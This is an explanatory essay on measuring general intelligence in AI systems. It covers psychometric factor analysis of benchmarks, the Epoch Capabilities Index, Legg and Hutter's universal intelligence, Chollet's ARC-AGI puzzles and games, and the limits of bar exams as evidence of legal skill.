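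In the protocol, evaluators first give the system private tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and finally report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. The published profiles are of imaginary systems, because good tests do not yet exist for many of the faculties, including attention, learning and metacognition.

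Comparing a system's scores with people's makes them more meaningful than bare percentages, but it can mislead readers who consider ten results together. Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the human median on even one faculty as a sign of significant weakness, yet most people would score below the median on at least one of the ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one in eleven would be. A system above the median on all ten would therefore be much more evenly capable than an average person. A system with one weak faculty might be no more uneven than most people, so how weak that faculty is matters more than whether it falls below the median.

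DeepMind's earlier framework, *Levels of AGI*, presented by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues in 2023, did use grades. A system is "competent" if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Each grade has a narrow version, for a single kind of task, and a general version, for a wide range of tasks. This framework compares systems with people who have the relevant skill, whereas the 2026 framework compares them with a sample of the educated public. The difference is large for specialised work such as writing contracts, where a system could outperform 99% of adults and still do worse than most lawyers.

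### Looking for a general factor in models' scores

The other way to use psychometrics is to analyse the models' own scores, treating models as the people and benchmarks as the mental tests, without starting from a map of human abilities. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two in mathematics, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories. Some of these correlations use as few as five shared models.

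Earlier studies had found similar patterns but disagreed on the number of factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell, who later led the DeepMind framework, and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found that three factors fitted the scores better than one, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and reported a strong general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge and reading. In a 2023 study, Ilić had estimated that the general factor accounted for 85% of the variance.

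Epoch AI's own analysis of more recent and more varied benchmarks, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, gives a lower share. It used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. That sum captured about half. All the large weights were positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

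The figures of 85% and a half could both be right, because a factor's share depends on who takes the tests and what the tests are. A sample that runs from tiny models to enormous ones will have a large general factor on almost any set of tests, as would a sample of people aged four to forty. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks, for example, covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test. If every model in a sample came out in the same year, the rankings might differ much more from one benchmark to another.

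### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the common dimension into a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which its *Overview* describes as a combination of 41 benchmarks. A model doesn't need to take them all. If one model has taken benchmarks X and Y and another has taken Y and Z, their results on Y link X to Z. With many such links, Epoch AI can jointly estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. The links also let the index compare models from different years, when the older benchmarks have become saturated and the newer ones were too hard for older models.

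*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, starts from a very simple assumption, that a model's score rises roughly in a straight line with its capability until the benchmark becomes too easy for it. The current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, uses a smooth S-shaped curve from educational testing:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

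C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α is how sharply the benchmark separates models with capability near D. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Its expected score is σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. At a capability of 166, the expected scores are 84% and 99%. ARC-AGI scores can barely rise beyond that point, while WeirdML can still separate stronger models from weaker ones.

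Only differences between C and D enter the formula, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave the highest score so far, 174, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with it. Small gaps between leading models mean little because the estimates are imprecise. In Epoch AI's figures for the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 is at 162.5, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, each with a 90% interval from about 159 to about 165. Estimates also change as results come in. Claude Fable 5.1 is at 164 in one of Epoch AI's analyses and at 166 in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

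According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Under the formula above, a 14-point gain multiplies the odds of success (the expected score divided by its shortfall from 100%) by about 3 on WeirdML and about 19 on ARC-AGI. The line is straight only in units like these. Replacing σ with a different curve could keep the models in the same order but make the line accelerate or slow down. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The index is good evidence that new models outscore old ones across many benchmarks, but using it to judge whether capability is improving steadily requires a further argument for the units.

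A single number also hides differences in a model's ability between domains. To measure these, Epoch AI keeps its estimates of difficulty and slope but recalculates each model's capability using only one domain's benchmarks. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, a model with a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general index of 166, a mathematics index of 170 and a software index of 164. Fable 5.1 has a lower general index, 164, but a higher software index, 167.

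The importance of Astra's six-point gap depends on the benchmark's slope. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and ARC-AGI's slope, a model at 170 would have an expected score of 50%, and a model at 164 only 22%. With WeirdML's gentler slope, the model at 164 would have an expected score of 38%. Both indices compare Astra with other models, so the gap does not show that it is better at mathematics than at programming in any absolute sense. The indices also can't show which field is advancing faster, since Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

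### Size as an explanation

The index's success could reflect model size rather than general ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) argues that the common factor in such studies is often just a stand-in for size. Larger models, which have more adjustable internal values (parameters), are better at nearly everything. If researchers don't account for size, scores on all the tests that improve with it will correlate with one another.

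A made-up example shows how much this could explain. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.7, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with model size. Among models of the same size, the correlation between the tests would be:

(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

Most of the apparent common ability would disappear. A researcher comparing two models of equal size could then learn little about their scores on one test from their scores on the other.

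Kearns compares three ways of modelling scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models that anyone can download. Psychologists favour factor models, which explain scores by hidden abilities and allow for measurement error but leave out model size. Computer scientists favour scaling laws, which predict performance from size but don't allow for measurement error. Kearns's "structured capabilities" model combines the two approaches, with size influencing several distinct capabilities that produce the scores, with some error. Once size is modelled separately, the dominant factor disappears. The combined model fits the data better for its complexity than the ordinary factor model does, and it predicts scores on held-back tests more accurately than the scaling laws do.

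This is strong evidence against interpreting the largest factor in that dataset as a mental faculty, but weaker evidence against the existence of general capability. If making a model larger improves it at almost everything, then general improvement is a real effect caused by size. Kearns's own model keeps that link from size to capabilities.

Size also explains less across generations of models than within one. In Epoch AI's figures, scores rise with size among Meta's four original LLaMA models, which have 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters and ECI scores of 96, 100, 107 and 110. But Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, scores 129, while a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, released in April 2026 with only 35 billion, scores 145. Better data and training methods probably explain the smaller model's lead. A study that spans several years therefore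 needs to account for a model's date and training as well as its size.

### Shared training aims as an explanation

A common factor could also arise because developers all want much the same things from their models. Epoch AI's analysis of "Claudiness" distinguishes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it gets improvement on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. The contingent world is close to Thomson's objection to Spearman, except that the correlations come from commercial demand instead of random overlap.

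The history of AI offers examples of each. AlphaGo beat the world's best players of the board game go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and turned out to outperform specialised programs at many language tasks.

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is slight evidence for the contingent view. It gives positive weight to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to video comprehension and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Anthropic has concentrated on software agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI admits that the component is only borderline statistically significant, but its later analysis, *Claude overperforms at software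 engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026), reported that the advantage in software had lasted through most generations of Claude. The mathematics gap may be closing, since two recent versions were within a point of their general index.

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether the general dimension predicts the results. It should in the deep world but not in the contingent one. Outsiders can't see the training data, however, so it is hard for them to know which benchmarks are unusual. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training a model on one skill alone and measuring how its other skills change. Correlations among finished models can't replace that experiment, because each model is the result of many training decisions at once.

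The two views lead to different forecasts. If the deep view is right, progress on today's benchmarks should carry over to tasks nobody has thought to train for. If the contingent view is right, capabilities can still improve in every area, but only as long as developers can pay for each improvement.

### Generality in a single system

A general factor summarises how scores vary across a population of models, so it is undefined for a single model. In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure that applies to a single system, in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They plot the system's success rate against task difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve, so it grows as the system solves more and harder tasks. Generality depends on how the successes are spread across difficulty levels. A perfectly general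 system solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it.

Suppose system A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above. System B solves half of the tasks at every level up to 10: all the verbal ones and none of the spatial ones. Both have the same capability, since 1 × 5 = 0.5 × 10, but A is much more general. Someone who knows A's level can predict its result on a new task from the task's difficulty alone, while predicting B's result also requires knowing whether the task is verbal or spatial.

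The formula behind the ECI can't capture this difference because it gives each model a single number, C. Any two models with the same C have the same expected score on every benchmark, and unevenness shows up only as error. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may have a low index and still be very capable in its own field.

The measure that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose depends on how difficulty is defined, which is a weakness because people and models find different tasks hard. Strong models have failed some puzzles that most people find easy, yet models easily do calculations that would take a person hours. A system could therefore look general on a scale based on human failure rates and uneven on one based on the failure rates of other models. The ADeLe Team, who rate individual tasks by the abilities they demand, make a related criticism of average scores,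 which is that the mix of tasks in a test rarely matches the mix in actual use when people use a model for almost anything.

### Predicting without a faculty

Users of an index may reasonably reply that they don't need a real faculty behind it. Economists find a price index useful without supposing that a single force sets every price. Freiesleben similarly defends talk of a model's "reasoning" on the grounds that it helps describe and predict what the model will do. Researchers who examine the internal workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition, so requiring an identified mechanism would rule out talk of most capabilities.

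Freiesleben wants researchers to map a construct's expected relations, called its nomological network, before they write a benchmark. CHC theory provides a ready-made network for reasoning. It lists the narrow tasks that belong to reasoning, which guards against a test that covers only the most convenient part, and it predicts which other abilities should rise and fall with reasoning. On this view, the general factor is one more prediction, that abilities will correlate systematically. Researchers can check these predictions more easily with models than with people, since few volunteers will sit through dozens of tests and researchers can give a model as many as their budget allows.

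The network may need to be different for machines. Freiesleben starts from the human version because listeners will understand "reasoning" in the human sense anyway, but expects that reasoning may have different connections in language models. GPT-5's results on the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues already fit the human network badly, with full marks in mathematics but zero for storing memories. Establishing a new network would take results from many models on the same battery. But this result is enough to make it unsafe to infer from GPT-5's skill at mathematics that it has a normal capacity to learn on the job, as we usually would with a person.

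Epoch AI reports that its index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, but a high figure is unsurprising because the index is built from those benchmarks. If the index is judged by how well it predicts, Kearns's procedure of predicting results that were not used in the fitting is a more demanding and informative test. Even success there would show only that the index predicts scores on other benchmarks, not outcomes outside them. An early result on such outcomes is discouraging. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

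## General intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks

Test batteries borrowed from human psychology and correlations between benchmarks both describe skills that models already have. Other researchers look for intelligence in how a system gets its skills. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined the field as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. According to José Hernández-Orallo, another founder, John McCarthy, wanted instead to make machines do tasks that they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for.

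In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet takes up McCarthy's idea and argues that no list of skills can define intelligence, because developers can make a system as skilled as they like at any listed task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that would have let them learn many other things. A chess program may instead get its skill from knowledge its programmers built in, or from more practice games than a person could play in a lifetime, and may be unable to learn anything else.

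The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever a computer managed something new, such as playing good checkers, critics said that it wasn't really thinking. Chollet argues that the critics had a point, even though they seemed to keep changing their standard, because the intelligence they saw belonged to the people who wrote the program.

Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want the task done. A company that needs bugs fixed has no reason to care whether a system learned to fix them from a thousand examples or a billion. Learning ability matters when the work will change in ways nobody planned for.

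### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In 2007 they turned this into a formula, which they called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent. An environment μ is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a stock market. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

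The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. Without weights like these, a sum over infinitely many environments could be infinite. Legg and Hutter chose to weight by simplicity because it matches Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. A program that only plays chess would score almost nothing, since chess is a fairly complicated environment and the program fails at nearly all the others.

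The formula doesn't need a list of skills, but nobody can compute it exactly. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so finding it requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually finish. Researchers can only approximate the formula, as Legg and Joel Veness did in 2011 when they estimated the scores of several simple learning programs by testing them in environments generated from short random programs.

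A deeper objection is that a program's length depends on the reference machine, which sets the language the program is written in. Suppose a maze takes a 10-bit program on one machine and a card game takes 15 bits. An agent that masters only the maze then gets 32 times as much credit as one that masters only the card game. On a second machine with a built-in instruction for card games, the card game might take 5 bits and the maze 15, so the card player would get 1,024 times as much credit as the maze solver.

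The usual defence is a theorem that limits how much the choice of machine can change measured complexity. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so two machines' measures of an environment's complexity never differ by more than the length of that program. That difference is proportionally small for very complex objects, but it matters here because an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity. A translation program of 100 bits allows the weight to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine gives it very nearly the highest possible score. Ranking agents by universal intelligence therefore requires a reason for choosing a particular machine, which the formula doesn't provide.

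### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

Giving all environments equal weight, to avoid favouring any of them, doesn't work. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, show that all learning algorithms do equally well on cases they haven't seen when results are averaged equally over every possible relation between inputs and outputs.

To see why, suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of five inputs, and a learner has seen the answers for three of them. The other two answers could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If all four are equally likely, any prediction will get one of the two answers right on average, so a learner that looks for patterns will do no better on average than one that guesses at random.

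The theorems don't rule out general intelligence, though people sometimes cite them as proof that it is impossible. They apply to an average over all possible rules, and nearly all of those rules have no pattern to find. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of bits can be compressed by more than 10 bits. The real world has a great deal of structure, so one learner can be better than another at almost everything anyone would want to learn. The theorems also don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because it gives more weight to simple environments.

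Calling one learner more general than another requires an assumption about which tasks count. Legg and Hutter assume that simple tasks count most. Chollet prefers to specify a range of tasks that matter to people, and thinks that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page but much worse at finding the longest one, although the two problems look almost the same mathematically.

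### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as the efficiency with which it acquires skills, and his definition has four parts. The scope is the range of tasks under consideration. Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts, whether from evolution or from a programmer. Experience is the relevant information that it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the training examples, so that a system can't succeed just by repeating what worked on them. Leaving out some weights and an average over different courses of training, the formula is:

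intelligence = average over the scope of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems both become perfect at a task (a skill of 1) with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2 and scores 0.6/0.3 = 2. The second needs experience of 0.8 and scores 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. They would tie on an ordinary benchmark, but the first is three times as intelligent by this measure. If the training examples contain the whole solution, the generalisation difficulty is zero, so even perfect performance scores zero.

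Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of the shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter do, so his formula is also impossible to compute exactly. It also leaves out how much computation a system uses, although he discusses ways to include this. The formula is useful in practice as a guide to designing tests. Designers of an intelligence test should report, or at least control, what the test-takers knew beforehand and how much practice they had.

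### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle the rule might be to fill in every closed shape, and in another to extend a line until it hits an obstacle.

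The test's design follows Chollet's definition of intelligence. It controls priors by requiring only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as object persistence and basic geometry. It limits experience by giving only a handful of examples per puzzle, and it makes generalisation difficult by giving each puzzle its own rule and keeping the puzzles used for official scores hidden. However, the test's scope is narrow, and its score is just the percentage of puzzles solved. It also can't restrict earlier practice, and a developer may have trained a model on millions of similar grids. Chollet himself listed the test's unquantified generalisation difficulty as one of its weaknesses.

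For years the puzzles remained hard for AI systems. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of them by trying out combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In Chollet's terms, the programmer supplied the priors and the program learned very little. Language models did worse. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that their scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, although the models had become much larger and better at most other things.

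Two methods that let a system adapt during the test then raised scores sharply in 2024. In test-time training, a model adjusts its parameters on the examples in each puzzle before answering. This method reached 53.5% in that year's competition. The other method lets a model reason at length. OpenAI's o3, which used it, scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles but not the hidden ones.

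ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning or the use of interacting rules. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. The organisers describe the puzzles as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that between two and ten people tried each puzzle and at least two solved it (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

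The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the hidden puzzles, far short of the 85% required for the grand prize. A year later, four teams passed 85%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen was first in the results of 4 December, with 91.25%. Entrants have to run their systems without internet access and on limited hardware, so they can't use the largest commercial models. Among those models, ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

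| Version | Released | What the test-taker must do | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Find a rule from a few pairs of grids | 20% (best competition entry, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Find rules that take several steps | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn a game without instructions | 0.51% (best model at launch) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

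The first version lasted about five years, and the third lasted less than six months.

### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, the controls or the goal, so the player has to explore, infer how the game works, guess what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

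Finishing a game level is weak evidence that a player has learned anything. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) tested a program that keeps a map of the screens it has reached and systematically tries the actions it hasn't yet taken. The program has no training and doesn't learn the rules, but it solved a median of 30 of 52 levels in a preview of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, far more than the leading language models of the time.

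The benchmark therefore scores action efficiency, which depends on how many moves a player needs to complete a game the first time they play it. Only moves that affect the game count, so a model can spend any amount of time thinking between them. The number of moves is close to the "experience" in Chollet's formula, because every move gives the player new information. A program that completes a game by trying everything will still score badly.

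For comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a score of 100% means completing every level in that many actions or fewer. An average person scores much less, partly because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score at 48% on the public games.

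The best AI model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched in March 2026. At the time, the *ARC-AGI-3* report stated that machines that could adapt very efficiently, and innovate as a result, were well out of reach. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

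The gap between Astra's two scores comes from how much earlier information the model can use. OpenAI had already noticed this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and, when the record of the game grew too long, its oldest part. The model still had its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

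Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he accepted general settings available to every customer (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the developer's own method of preserving earlier reasoning.

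ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, they range from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, which let Astra build on its earlier reasoning, they range only from 96.7% to 99.9%, so the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. The best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 with the standard harness.

Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. The adapter score is better evidence of Astra's capability, because the standard harness discards reasoning that the model could have used. The adapter score also allows a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness still separates the leading models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able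 to solve the games under the standard conditions too.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the organisers, who had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could finish. They found that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people do.

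ARC Prize calls the result a milestone but does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test only a small part of that ability. They have a fixed format, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. Much of what people learn to do, such as managing a team or raising a child, has none of these features. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that AGI exists. It builds each version to measure the remaining gap between people and machines, so a perfect score shows only that one version no longer detects the gap.

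### Learning ability or familiarity

One interpretation of these results is that AI systems have acquired the ability Chollet set out to test. The official scores came from unpublished games, so the models couldn't have memorised the solutions. Astra's notes also suggest that it was learning. It recorded the rules of each game in its own compact algebraic shorthand, which it used to plan sequences of moves.

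Learning new tasks does not seem to require the largest commercial models either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that uses an open model on a single graphics processor. During a game, it learns only by testing guesses and recording which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games.

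The other interpretation is that any finite test of novelty becomes a familiar kind of task. Once the format is public, developers can generate huge numbers of similar practice tasks. The *ARC-AGI-3* report suggests that this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two versions. One sign it cites is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned that numbering.

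The organisers required every game to be new, but their practical check was lenient. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. If the separate programs are as short as possible, the joint program can't be shorter than the longer of the two. It can therefore save half the total only if the two are equally long and solving one game almost completely solves the other. This check catches near-copies, but two games that share most of their ideas would pass.

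The series' history somewhat supports the second interpretation, since leading models' scores dropped sharply with each new version while people could still solve the tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, though, part of the drop came from the harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reached 99% on the public games in July 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without retraining the models. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use it to plan. They built the harness for these games and tested it on public ones, so their result is not a fair measure of general learning, but it suggests that the models could do much more than the launch scores implied.

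In terms of Chollet's formula, the disagreement is about the size of Astra's priors. The score measures how well Astra plays and how few moves it needs, but not how much of each solution it already knew. Astra may have known little about such games beforehand and learned remarkably fast, or its training may have covered most of the ideas the designers used, so that it only had to work out which ones applied. Calling this training "experience" instead of "priors" would make no difference, because the formula adds the two together.

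Some researchers therefore care less about the top score than about how little training a system needs. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half, and argues that ARC-AGI-1 is not yet saturated as a test of learning from little data. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. These systems score far below the leading models, but their priors are much easier to account for.

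The two interpretations are partly compatible. Astra probably couldn't have finished hidden games in half the usual number of moves without working out at least some of their rules as it played. It's unclear how far this ability extends beyond small games with fixed rules.

The most direct way to find out would be to test finished models on tasks designed by people who have never worked on ARC. Some tasks could stay close to the ARC-AGI-3 format, while others could have hidden information, random events or goals that change halfway through. People would take the same tests to show whether the unfamiliar tasks are simply harder. If models' scores fell much more steeply than people's as the tasks became less like ARC, familiarity would be the better explanation. If the models kept scoring about as well, they would have the more general ability.

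A developer could also train two copies of a model, one with puzzles and games of this kind in its training data and one without. The difference between their scores would show how much of the result came from practice with similar tasks.

The next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, may not settle the matter. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch it in early 2027 and that it will test whether systems can invent new ideas, not just apply known ones. Low scores could mean that models had only become familiar with the earlier formats, or that learning a game's rules and inventing something are different abilities.

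## The bar exam and the work of lawyers

Many organisations would pay for an AI system that can do a lawyer's work. An obvious way to look for one is to give systems the bar exam, which nearly every American state requires people to pass before they may practise law. When GPT-4 passed a bar exam in 2023, many people took the result as evidence about its ability to do legal work. Illinois Tech, where one of the researchers teaches, announced in a press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), that AI could perform "complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans".

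### What a licensing exam takes for granted

A two-day exam can test only part of what a lawyer needs. Licensing authorities can accept this because they already know a lot about the candidates. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) point out in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* that a typical candidate must complete at least seven years of higher education, including a law degree, before sitting the exam. Someone who has done that can almost certainly follow a long conversation, remember last week's meeting and ask a question when a story seems inconsistent, so the examiners don't need to test these abilities.

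An invented example shows how this goes wrong when the candidate is a machine. Suppose that a competent lawyer needs the knowledge that the exam tests and also some practical skills that it doesn't test. If the exam is evidence of the skills only through the knowledge, the chance that a candidate who passes is competent is:

P(competent | pass) = P(knowledge | pass) × P(skills | knowledge)

Suppose the exam detects the knowledge perfectly, so the first term is 1. If 90% of people with the knowledge also have the skills, but only 20% of comparable AI models with the knowledge do, then 90% of the people who pass are competent, compared with 20% of the models, even though the questions and marking are identical.

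A more accurate exam would barely help. If 5% of those who passed did so by luck, the two figures would be 85.5% and 19%, and removing all the luck would raise them only to 90% and 20%. The gap between them comes from the second term, which depends on the candidates, not on the quality of the exam questions.

Nobody knows the real share for AI models, which could be higher or lower than 20%. An evaluator could test the practical skills directly instead of guessing, but those tests would then provide the evidence that the exam cannot.

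The choice of individual questions also depends on facts about people. According to Roschelle's *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, test makers usually try out a large number of candidate questions on a sample of people and keep the ones that separate stronger students from weaker ones. People who answer these questions correctly therefore tend to know the subject. Nobody has shown that the same is true of language models, which may reach the right answer in another way. Roschelle compares them to a housepainter he met on a flight, who had read about physics in encyclopedias and could talk about it for hours but had gaps that no physicist would have. The point about how test makers choose questions does not depend on this comparison.

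The bar exam is closed-book, so a person who can recite hundreds of legal rules has probably studied hard and thought about many of them. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, observes that a model trained on an enormous amount of text is in effect taking an open-book exam. The model's recall of the rules is therefore much weaker evidence that it has the other abilities that people with such recall usually have.

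### GPT-4's score

GPT-4 took the Uniform Bar Exam, which most states use. Half of the 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 from six essays, and 80 from two performance tests. In each performance test, candidates write a document such as a legal memo, using facts and sources that the examiners provide. States set their own pass marks, between 260 and 273.

Katz and colleagues used an official practice exam for the multiple-choice half. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 68.0% for human candidates. It did best in contract law (88.1%) and worst in civil procedure (61.1%), which was also the hardest subject for people.

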